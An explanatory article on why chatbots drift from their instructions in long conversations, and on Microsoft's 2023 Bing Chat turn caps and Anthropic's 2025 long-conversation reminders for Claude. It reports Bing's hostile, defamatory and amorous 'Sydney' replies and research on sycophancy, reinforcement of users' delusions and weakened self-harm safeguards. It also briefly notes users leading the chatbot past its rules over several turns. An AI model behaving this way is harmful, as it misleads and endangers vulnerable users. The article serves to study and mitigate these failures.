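# Long-conversation reminders and conversation-length caps in consumer chatbots

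## Why long chats go wrong and what a deployer can change

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting how a given text continues. The deployer, the company that runs a chatbot and decides what text its model reads, writes instructions for how the chatbot should behave. The chatbot mostly follows these instructions in short conversations, but its behaviour can drift from them in long ones. Deployers have tried several remedies. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its search chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, and Anthropic began adding reminder text to long conversations with Claude in 2025. Both of these remedies change the text that the model reads.

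### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It produces one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. The model keeps no memory of a chat between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the deployer's software assembles one long text, and the model reads all of it. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, followed by every earlier message and reply in order, and then the newest message. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write this sequence as s, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on up to aᵢ, where s is the system prompt, each a is a user message and each b is a reply. The model then produces bᵢ.

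All of this text makes up the context. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Li and colleagues call this a "round" and use "turn" for a single message. The context grows with every turn, while the system prompt stays the same length. Drift means that a model's behaviour moves away from its instructions as the conversation goes on.

To measure drift, Li and colleagues had two copies of one model talk to each other, one as the user and one as the chatbot, each with its own system prompt. A prompt could be as simple as "always reply in French." They then went back to each of the eight rounds, replaced the user's message with a test question, and used a short program to score the new answer. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. Over 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within the eight rounds, and OpenAI's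 GPT-3.5 drifted too.

Those models are now old, but 2026 models still drift, some badly and some hardly at all. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the transcript of a long coding session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, a model typically answers that it has no preferences, but after the session many named Python. Seventeen of the 23 lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner. In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted most and OpenAI's GPT-6 barely drifted. The size of the effect depends on which model does the scoring, so the differences between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

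### Two proposed causes

One explanation is that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier text, as a chat grows. For each token it produces, the model assigns a weight to every token before it, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, a 300-token system prompt would hold 30% of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 30,000. Li and colleagues tracked the actual share in one part of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. It stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas equal weights would have produced a smooth decline. Their mathematical explanation, which applies to a simplified model, is that text generated from the prompt stays close to the prompt in the model's internal space, while the user's text adds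 new directions and reduces the prompt's influence.

The prompt's falling share of attention and the model's worsening behaviour could still be two separate effects of a long chat. To test this, Li and colleagues increased the prompt's share by raising it to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a general-knowledge test. This makes it more plausible that the falling share causes the worse behaviour, but does not settle the question, because extra attention to the prompt might improve instruction-following even if something else had weakened it.

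There is also evidence that dilution does not explain all drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that divergence from a reference model settled at a stable level, whereas dilution should increase it for as long as the chat lasts. Their runs lasted only about ten turns, however. Dilution should also occur with any long text, but Ding and colleagues measured drift as the difference between each real coding session and meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone cannot explain what they found. Across 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. But their questions tested the manner a model acquires in training, and an instruction that exists only in the system prompt may be easier to dilute.

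The other explanation is that a language model continues text, so its own earlier replies work as examples. After twenty replies in a certain manner, the most likely continuation is a twenty-first in the same manner. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "context pollution" and gives a case from real chat logs. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and three turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug. When the earlier reply was removed from the context, the model wrote the code correctly.

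In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations to measure how often a behaviour in one reply recurred in the next. On one set of sensitive requests, averaged over three open models, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, persisted less strongly, and factual error least. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns. Some of this persistence could come from the study's design, because consecutive questions were similar and might draw similar replies even from a model that had not seen the earlier turns. Persistence weakened when the questions came in random order.

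Both causes may operate in the same chat, but they call for different fixes. If the system prompt has lost influence, repeating it near the end of the context should help. If the model is following the pattern of its earlier replies, they will still influence it after the instruction is repeated, so removing them is the more direct fix.

### Three different failures

The word "drift" covers failures that have little in common from the user's side. In the simplest, the chatbot stops following an instruction. Suppose a recipe service tells its chatbot to give all quantities in grams. It does so for a dozen turns, then gives the flour in cups, though the user never mentioned cups. Li and colleagues' French-speaking chatbots failed in the same way. A shrinking share of attention explains this kind of failure better than it explains the others.

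A user can also lead a chatbot into a new character. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether it is conscious and keep telling it to stop hiding behind its training. Thirty turns later, it might have taken a name and be writing that it dreads the end of the chat. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied such changes inside three open models. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, and tracked the models' position along it through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. They had no system prompt, so this was a shift away from the character that training had produced rather than from written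 instructions.

Users play a large part in this. Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position fairly well from the newest user message alone, but could predict little from it about how far the model had moved since its previous reply. That fits a user who keeps asking for the other character better than it fits slow decay. In the experiment of Li and colleagues, too, the chatbot gradually took up the instruction given to the simulated user. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, saw a similar pull when different models debated each other over 20 turns. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners. A new character need not be harmful, but Lu and colleagues found that models further from the assistant character complied more often with harmful requests.

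The third failure is that the chatbot increasingly agrees with a user's false beliefs. For example, a woman suspects that her neighbour's porch light is blinking in code. The chatbot at first suggests a loose bulb, but sixty turns later it is helping her keep a table of the messages. Its tone may not have changed, and if the system prompt asks for warmth and support, the chatbot may still be following that instruction.

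The effect of conversation history on how often a chatbot agrees with its user varies by model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and asked models for personal advice with and without that history. Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to side with the user when given a profile condensed from that person's chats, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the preceding conversations were synthetic and unrelated to the user.

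The evidence on delusions comes from people who came to harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone before the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages kept half their influence for about two and a half of its later replies, and over time this became the strongest influence in the conversation. This pattern fits the idea that earlier replies act as examples for later ones, but chat logs show only which messages tend to follow others and can't establish cause.

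*DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) tests this more directly by varying how much history precedes the same conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when another 350 earlier messages were added.

### Where a deployer can act

A deployer can act in five places to prevent drift or to achieve restoration, which is the return of a drifted conversation to the behaviour its instructions specify. The five differ most in what text they leave in the model's input.

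| Measure | What the deployer does | What remains in the context |
|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | Accepts no further messages, for example after a turn cap, a fixed limit on the number of turns | Nothing; a new chat starts from the system prompt |
| Clear the context | Removes the earlier conversation so that the model starts afresh | The system prompt and whatever the user writes next |
| Insert a reminder | Adds instruction text for the model to a conversation already under way | The whole conversation, plus the reminder |
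| Address the person | Shows a break notice, a message to the user that suggests a pause or states that the chatbot is an AI | The whole conversation, unchanged |
| Switch or retrain the model | Has a different or altered model write the next reply | The whole conversation, including the old model's replies |

Only ending the chat or clearing its history removes the drifted replies. A deployer can also clear just part of the history, and Huang and colleagues tested how much can be removed before the quality of the replies suffers. In real conversations, 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping everything, and so did keeping only the last exchange. Deleting the entire history made the replies substantially worse.

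Shortening the context doesn't necessarily remove drift, though. Coding assistants routinely compress their history when it gets too long. Ding and colleagues looked at 169 such compressions and found that average drift was almost the same before and after.

Reminders and break notices leave every earlier reply in the conversation. A reminder adds new text for the model to read, and in the trials in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), reminders slowed drift but did not stop it. A break notice can work only by influencing the user, who may stop or come back in a different frame of mind.

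Switching models in the middle of a chat does not give it a fresh start, because the new model inherits the old one's replies as its own. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models in roughly this position by giving each a transcript that Claude had produced, and most of them drifted. A newer model is not a safe choice in itself either, since Moore found that later and larger models in the same family were not better on every kind of delusion-linked behaviour.

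A deployer with access to a model's internal activity while it runs can also alter that activity. Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping to keep the activity of two models from falling below a set level on the assistant direction. This cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous character by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. A deployer that rents its model from another company usually lacks this access and can change only the text and the choice of model.

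## Capping the conversation: Bing Chat from February 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, on 7 February 2023, using technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Only people on a waiting list could use the preview. It started with no limit on conversation length, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped every conversation at five turns.

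### Hostile and amorous replies

Within days of the launch, testers were sharing screenshots of strange replies. One tester, Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, described a long conversation with Bing Chat in *Is Bing too belligerent?* The chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes and denied having made them. It then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

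The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times. Bing Chat called itself Sydney, a name that Microsoft had used internally, and wrote that it loved Roose and that Roose did not love his spouse. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reports that when Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help with buying a rake, Bing Chat listed sensible things to consider and then declared its love again. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, which still included the earlier declarations.

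Microsoft already had a filter that could delete replies after the model had written them. In the same conversation, it removed passages about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, according to a New York Times report carried by SupplyChainBrain, but it evidently did not remove the declarations of love.

Microsoft gave its first explanation on the evening of Wednesday 15 February, and Roose's column appeared the next morning, as GeekWire noted. In Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, the company wrote that replies could go wrong in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions." They could become repetitive, or users could provoke replies in a tone that Microsoft had not intended. The post proposed two causes:

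- A very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering.
- The model sometimes picks up the tone of the user's messages.

Only the first of these depends directly on length. A rude message can draw a rude reply as early as the second turn, although Microsoft wrote that the problem took a lot of prompting to produce. The post also didn't include rates of bad replies at different conversation lengths, so "15 or more" is best read as a rough observation from one week of use rather than a measured threshold.

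Length may not have been the main problem. O'Brien pointed out that ChatGPT, which used similar technology, was far less likely to produce insults. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told him that Microsoft appeared to have removed safeguards that OpenAI had built. Narayanan also said it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot sometimes defamed people. Microsoft had received similar complaints during a public test in India in November 2022, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

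Microsoft nevertheless addressed conversation length first. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told The New York Times that the company was considering a limit, and it introduced one on Friday 17 February.

### What happened after the fifth turn

In the announcement, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft set limits of five turns per conversation, which it called a session, and 50 turns per day.

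Bing's software counted the turns, and after the fifth it prompted the user to start a new topic. The user then clicked a broom icon beside the text box, which cleared the context. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explained that Bing Chat would not answer any further messages until the user did this. The software did not check how the conversation was going, so it ended useful exchanges as well as hostile ones after five replies.

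For the fifth reply, the model's input included the system prompt, five user messages and four of its own replies. After the user clicked the broom, the input included only the system prompt and the next message. Clearing the earlier messages keeps them from diluting the system prompt and leaves no earlier replies for the model to imitate.

Clearing the context also removes useful material, including the user's requirements, established facts and the draft in progress, along with any bad replies. The tester DaleRoss (2023), in *Please consider increasing the number of interactions with Bing Chat*, described using the chatbot to create a programming class. In a task like that, the sixth message might ask for a harder exercise for the second lesson, but after a reset that lesson would no longer be in the model's context.

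The user can paste old material into the new conversation but has to know which parts matter, and pasted replies may bring back some of the old pattern. Huang and colleagues found that earlier material is often needed in real conversations.

A turn cap also limits text imprecisely, since five turns with long pasted documents can fill more of the context than thirty short questions. In 2024, Microsoft's free version accepted up to 4,000 characters per message in one mode and 8,000 in the others, according to *Features in Copilot*. Five messages at those limits would total 20,000 to 40,000 characters, not counting replies. If drift comes from a shrinking share of attention to the system prompt, it depends on the amount of text, which a turn cap controls only loosely. The cap works more directly if drift comes from the model imitating its own replies, because under a five-turn limit the model's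 context never contains more than four of them.

Some users got around the chatbot's rules by leading it through a series of prompts. Popular Science noted that this would be much harder in five turns, an effect of the cap that did not depend on drift. Users could still start again as soon as the context was cleared. The daily limit of 50 turns, enough for ten full conversations, reduced the number of attempts they could make in a day.

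### How many conversations the cap cut short

Microsoft had said that trouble appeared at 15 questions, but it set the cap at five and did not explain the gap in its announcement. It gave figures on use, not risk. Microsoft said the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The cap would have affected more than the roughly 1% of conversations Microsoft cited, because that figure counts only those with 50 or more messages. Microsoft did not say whether "messages" included the chatbot's replies. If so, 50 messages are 25 turns, or five times the cap; if not, they are 50 turns, or ten times the cap. Either way, the figure leaves out conversations of six to 24 turns, all of which the cap would have cut short.

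A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% had at least 15, which is more than seven turns if replies count as messages and at least 15 turns if they do not. Either way, at least one conversation in ten had exceeded Microsoft's new five-turn limit. The true share may have been higher, because a six-turn conversation has only 12 messages if replies count, and so falls within the 90%.

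Neither of Microsoft's percentages shows how many people the cap affected, because a few testers could have held all the long conversations or many testers could have held one each. Suppose that 1,000 testers each held ten conversations, and that one conversation in ten was too long for the cap. The cap would have affected 10% of testers if the same 100 people held all the long conversations, but every tester if each held exactly one.

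A long conversation also counts the same as a short one in these percentages, although it accounts for more of the chatbot's use. If 90 conversations have three turns each and ten have 20 each, the long ones are a tenth of the conversations but contain 200 of the 470 turns. A five-turn cap would remove 150 of those 200 turns.

Microsoft said that very few of the long conversations had gone wrong. In its post of 21 February, it referred to "a handful of cases," and Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, used similar words to NPR when there were about a million testers. Both statements covered only the cases that Microsoft knew about, and people do not report every bad reply. But if problems were even roughly as rare as the company believed, nearly all the conversations that the cap cut short were harmless.

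### From five turns to no limit

Microsoft first raised the caps after four days, to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. The company wrote in its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that many testers wanted longer chats back and that it intended to restore them. Three days later it raised the daily limit to 100 turns and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it, as Neowin reported in *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

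Users noticed the rise to eight turns before Microsoft announced it, and Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, then confirmed it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. The limit soon dropped back to six by accident. Parakhin apologised for the error and gave the new daily limit of 120 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns as Microsoft continues to expand*.

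Staff gave general reasons for the increases. Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" when he announced ten turns on 8 March, in a message quoted by Digital Trends (2023). At the end of March another vice president, Michael Schechter, confirmed a rise to 20 and said Microsoft had tested it first, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, announced 30 turns on 1 June, in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

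| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

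Microsoft and the press often wrote "chats" for what the table calls turns. Within about a month of introducing the cap, Microsoft again allowed conversations of 15 turns, the length it had associated with trouble. By June it allowed 30.

With the June release, Bing Chat also began keeping a history of past conversations, and Microsoft told users that they could continue conversations that had reached the old limit of 20 turns. Reaching the limit had originally meant losing the context, but users could now reopen a stopped conversation with its earlier replies in place.

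By September 2023, Parakhin described the cap mainly as a way to slow down automated users and remind people to start a new conversation when the topic changed, and no longer as a protection against strange behaviour. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," he wrote in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He added that Microsoft could have had a model detect a change of topic, but the extra step would have slowed the chatbot.

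Microsoft removed the limits in stages. In January 2024, after the chatbot had been renamed Copilot, Schechter said the free version no longer had a daily limit, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). On 2 April 2024 Microsoft removed both the daily limit and the turn cap for paying business customers and gave them priority access to GPT-4 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4 Turbo could read 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 32,768 for older versions of GPT-4. Reading more text at once allows longer conversations, but it does not by itself stop a model from drifting.

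Customers without a subscription kept the 30-turn cap for longer, and Microsoft's feature table still listed it in July 2024. The cap on the free consumer version probably ended that October, after Microsoft launched a redesigned Copilot on the 1st (Silicon Republic, *All you need to know about Microsoft’s newest Copilot upgrades*, 2024). The best evidence for the date is *Copilot*, a support request that Chobitsu posted on 26 October 2024. Chobitsu mentioned a recent update that had removed the limit on messages per conversation, and described a single conversation of roughly 10,000 messages that had ended in an error.

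Statements from Microsoft's staff suggest that the cap gradually lost its purpose. Users wanted longer conversations, the company had grown more confident in the chatbot's behaviour, and by late 2023 the limit mostly served to deter automated use. Some limits remain for other reasons. A Microsoft support page from August 2026 offers free chat "subject to available capacity and limits." According to a reply in the forum thread *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, the business version has a maximum conversation length that Microsoft does not publish.

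### Whether the cap worked

In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attributed Sydney's behaviour to two hours of prompting that Microsoft had not anticipated, and said, "We were able to fix the problem in 24 hours." The fixes he described included the limits on questions and conversation length. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, who had tried the chatbot before and after, told him that it was no longer fun.

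A five-turn cap rules out a conversation like Roose's, so Smith was right in that sense. It is harder to say whether the cap reduced bad replies in conversations of five turns or fewer.

The cap could not have prevented hostile replies that came early in a conversation. O'Brien found that Bing Chat became defensive "after just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes. The subject seems to have mattered at least as much as the length. According to an NPR transcript published by GPB, the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on the chatbot. Under a five-turn cap, a user can still ask that question in the first turn and ask it again after clearing the context.

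Microsoft restricted such subjects with separate rules, introduced at almost the same time as the cap. Popular Science reported that on the same Friday, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from discussing itself. By the following Wednesday, the chatbot was also ending conversations that mentioned feelings or Sydney. In *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (The Star, 2023), a Bloomberg reporter describes clicking on a question Bing had suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Bing refused to continue. When the reporter asked to call it Sydney, it ended the conversation. Rules like these would have interrupted much of what Roose and O'Brien published, even without a limit on length.

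Within two weeks, Parakhin announced a new version of the system prompt, "v96," that would change the chatbot's tone and relax some of its restrictions. Neowin reported that he called it a prerequisite for raising the turn limit. About a week after the rise to six turns, Microsoft introduced three tone settings, Precise, Balanced and Creative, and a counter that showed users how many turns they had left. In the post announcing these changes, Microsoft said it had also corrected behaviour that made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial."

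That last correction suggests that the cap had not ended defensive replies, since Microsoft was still working on them when conversations were limited to six turns. But the wording could also refer to the curt refusals that the new rules had produced.

Microsoft made other changes alongside the later increases. It raised the limit to eight turns in the same week that it released the tone settings. Another increase coincided with an adjustment that made replies in Balanced mode quicker and shorter, according to Neowin's *Bing chat turn limits*. When Microsoft removed the cap for business customers, it also gave them a new model. Microsoft had also expanded access from a few thousand people to about a million within weeks, and the later users may have asked different questions.

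With so many changes close together, nobody can work out the cap's own effect from what Microsoft published. Its posts give no rate of bad replies before or after 17 February. Microsoft could have measured the effect by randomly assigning testers different caps and keeping everything else the same. More simply, it could have used its logs to compare the first five turns of conversations before and after the five-turn cap. The cap removes later turns but doesn't change the text the model reads in those five, so if bad replies became rarer there too, the cause was probably one of the other changes or users behaving differently.

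Raising the cap was a weak test of whether it alone had been holding back the hostile and amorous replies. If it had, they should have returned as the limit rose to 15, 20 and then 30 turns. Microsoft kept raising it, which suggests that the company did not see enough of these replies to worry it, and that the new rules, prompts and settings were by then doing much to prevent them. But if Parakhin was right, hardly anyone was holding conversations of 30 turns, so the higher limits did little to test how the chatbot behaved in long conversations.

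## Inserting a reminder: Claude from 2025

Microsoft's cap stopped every conversation at the same point and removed its text. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, took a milder approach in 2025. It let long conversations continue but began adding several hundred words of instructions to the end of the user's messages, so the model reads them last before answering.

### How the text reaches the model

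Anthropic describes its long-conversation reminders in the system prompts it publishes for Claude's website and apps. In the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two models from autumn 2025, Anthropic warned Claude that it might forget its instructions over long conversations, so a set of reminders might appear between tags named "long_conversation_reminder". Anthropic adds the tagged text to the end of the user's message, and Claude should follow it if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

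In the notation of Li and colleagues, the newest message aᵢ becomes aᵢ + r, where r is the reminder, and the rest of the context stays the same. Suppose a novelist, forty turns into a chat, asks whether the second chapter should open with the funeral. The chat window shows only that question, but the model reads the question followed by the tagged instructions.

Developers of other systems also put reminders at the end of the context because the model's attention to its opening instructions fades over time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains this approach for OpenDev, a coding assistant.

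Putting the reminder at the end also saves money. A deployer can store the model's work on the unchanged beginning of a context and reuse it for the next message, which is called prompt caching. If the deployer edits the system prompt partway through a chat, the model has to process everything after the edit again. Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that adding text at the end leaves the stored part intact.

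### When it began and what triggers it

Anthropic was telling Claude about the reminders by about the end of September 2025. Sonnet 4.5's version number includes the date 29 September, and the list of current models in Sonnet 4.5's prompt omits Haiku 4.5. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, dates Haiku 4.5's first prompt to 15 October.

Users date the first reminders a little earlier. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a 2026 post on a site about "relational AI", dates them to the previous summer.

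A remark by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, fits that date. In a New York Times article excerpted that August in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Askell said that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognise that what they are saying has become absurd. Anthropic wanted Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern at mood shifts or grandiose thoughts, and had introduced a new system to do this. That system may have been the reminder, which contains similar instructions, or a change to the system prompt, since the prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, released in early August, contains them too.

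Less is known about what triggers the reminder. Since November 2025, Anthropic has told Claude that reminders in general may arrive when a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, flags the user's message or when "some other condition" is met. For the long-conversation reminder, that condition is presumably length, but the prompts do not specify what length, or whether the text comes once or with every message after a certain point.

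The Codependent AI post describes both kinds of trigger, a length threshold and a classifier's flag. But the writer adopts Claude's voice in that passage, and a model receives the text of a reminder but has no access to the software that sends it. A user quoted in UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* complained that every recent chat had turned into a discussion of the reminders once it was long enough. This fits a length threshold, though it is one person's experience.

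A length threshold, like Microsoft's cap, applies to every long conversation. It would trigger the same instructions for someone proofreading a long manuscript as for someone sliding into a delusion. A classifier could pick out people sliding into delusions, but it would miss some of them and wrongly flag other users.

### What the 2025 text contained

Anthropic's prompt pages describe the reminder without reproducing it. The full text comes from users' copies and has 526 words in eight passages. UX Magazine noted that some users could see the instructions in the reasoning Claude displays before a reply.

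The copied text is probably genuine. All eight passages appear word for word, and in the same order, in the Opus 4.1 system prompt that Anthropic published, while the Sonnet 4.5 prompt contains only half of them. However, someone could have assembled a fake from the Opus 4.1 prompt.

| Passage in the reminder | Words | In Sonnet 4.5's published prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage self-destructive behaviour, even on request | 64 | Yes, word for word |
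| Do not open a reply by praising the user's question or idea | 31 | No |
| Do not use emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one | 36 | Yes, word for word |
| Do not write actions between asterisks unless the user asks for this | 20 | Yes, word for word |
| Assess theories and claims critically instead of agreeing automatically | 159 | No |
| Do not reinforce beliefs that may be symptoms of mania or psychosis; raise concerns openly | 78 | Yes, word for word |
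| Give honest feedback even if the user will not like it | 88 | No |
| Break character in role-play if the user seems confused or at risk | 50 | No |

The passage on wellbeing lists addiction, unhealthy eating or exercise, and harsh self-criticism as examples of self-destructive behaviour. In ambiguous cases, Claude should try to ensure that the user is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. The next three short passages are style rules, which a model could easily stop following as a conversation gets longer.

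The passage on theories is the longest by far. Claude should point out flaws, factual errors and missing evidence, and should not call an incorrect theory true out of politeness. With symbolic ideas, such as those in religious texts or psychoanalysis, Claude can acknowledge that they are not literal claims while still discussing them critically. It should be kind and present its criticisms as its own opinion.

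The mental health instructions cover signs that a user may unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment with reality. Claude should share its concerns without sugar-coating them or treating the person like a child, and can suggest talking to a professional or someone the person trusts. It should watch for escalation even if the conversation began harmlessly. Under the passage on feedback, Claude should be just as candid about personal matters, for example by staying objective about a user's conflicts with other people.

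The passages on theories, mental health and feedback make up more than 60% of the reminder's words. Anthropic therefore seems to have been mainly concerned with chatbots agreeing with false beliefs, as in the porch light example, and less with chatbots forgetting formatting rules. The role-play passage covers chatbots that have taken on another character, but it applies only when the user seems confused or at risk.

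Anthropic left out some parts of the Opus 4.1 prompt that are also relevant to long conversations. One passage advises Claude to keep its personality and principles when it cannot refute a philosophical argument against them. That advice would apply when a user keeps telling a chatbot to stop hiding behind its training.

The mental health passage applies only if Claude notices signs of trouble, which Askell had said is difficult for a chatbot deep in a long conversation. After sixty turns of helping to decode a porch light, a model may not see the latest message as a sign of trouble. The passage on theories applies to every theory a user presents, so Claude doesn't have to notice trouble first. This makes it more likely to work in a conversation that has already gone wrong, but it also brings criticism into conversations that were going well.

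### Whether the text reminds or instructs

The name "reminder" implies that the model already has the instructions. This was true for Opus 4.1, because the reminder repeated parts of its system prompt word for word.

For Sonnet 4.5, however, four of the passages, 198 words in all, repeat parts of its published prompt, and the other 328 words do not appear there. If Sonnet 4.5 received this text, most of it would have first appeared partway through the conversation. A passage that was not among a conversation's original instructions cannot restore the behaviour they specify, although it may still improve the replies.

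The users' copy does not show which models received the text. Anthropic may have written it for Opus 4.1 and kept using it after shortening the system prompt for Sonnet 4.5, or it may have sent Sonnet 4.5 a different version.

The published prompt may also be incomplete. Anthropic explains on its current *System prompts* page that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. In September 2026, Willison, who keeps a public archive of the prompts, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that was missing from its published prompt. The model replied that its context also included separate blocks of instructions for features such as memory and web search. The four missing passages could have been in a similar block in 2025, although they don't relate to any particular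 feature.

Training is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes combining model training with product measures for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and discusses how the company had reduced sycophancy. If Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to avoid flattery, it would not need a rule against it in the system prompt. The reminder would then restate what the model had already learned, but could still return the model to its usual manner after a conversation had drifted.

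Repeating some instructions changes their balance with the rest, even if the wording is identical. In the Opus 4.1 prompt, Anthropic also asked Claude to keep a natural, warm and empathetic tone in emotional conversations, but the reminder leaves this out. After a reminder, the instruction to be critical appears twice, the second time next to the user's newest message, while the instruction to be warm appears only once, at the start of the conversation. Some users complained that Claude became cold or suspicious in long chats.

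### What it costs to repeat the text

English text averages about three-quarters of a word per token, so the reminder's 526 words come to roughly 700 tokens, though the exact number depends on how a given model divides text. When the reminder is attached to a 20-word user message (about 27 tokens), the user's own words make up less than 4% of the message the model receives.

If Anthropic's software attached the reminder to 30 messages in a row, it would add 21,000 tokens. The user's own messages would add only about 800 tokens, and replies of 150 words each would add another 6,000. The reminders would make up about three-quarters of the text added over those 30 turns.

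The total number of reminder tokens the model processes depends on whether the software removes earlier copies. If it removes each copy before the next message, the model processes 700 tokens of reminder per reply, or 21,000 over the 30 replies. If every copy stays, the model processes one copy for the first reply, two for the second and so on up to 30 for the last, for a total of 465 copies, or about 325,000 tokens. Prompt caching makes it cheaper to process the old copies again, but they still take up space in the context.

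The reminders could also make the original problem worse. Suppose the context already holds 20,000 tokens when the reminders start, including a 2,000-token system prompt. Thirty more turns would bring it to 26,800 tokens without reminders, or 47,800 if every copy were kept. If the model weighed all tokens equally, the system prompt's share would be 7.5% without reminders and 4.2% with them. The eight passages would gain influence while the rest of the system prompt, such as the rules about weapons and child safety, would lose it.

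Removing old copies also changes the earlier part of the context, so the stored work from that point on can't be reused. In 2026 Anthropic began testing a solution that lets developers who build their own products on Claude mark an instruction so that the model reads it for only one turn. The instruction remains in the stored conversation, but after the next user message the model no longer receives it and the developer no longer pays for it. Anthropic recommends the feature for "per-turn reminders that shouldn't pile up."

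### Whose words the model is reading

Claude receives its context in labelled parts, and the label normally shows whether the deployer, the user or the model wrote the text. The reminder is an exception because Anthropic writes it but places it in the user's part.

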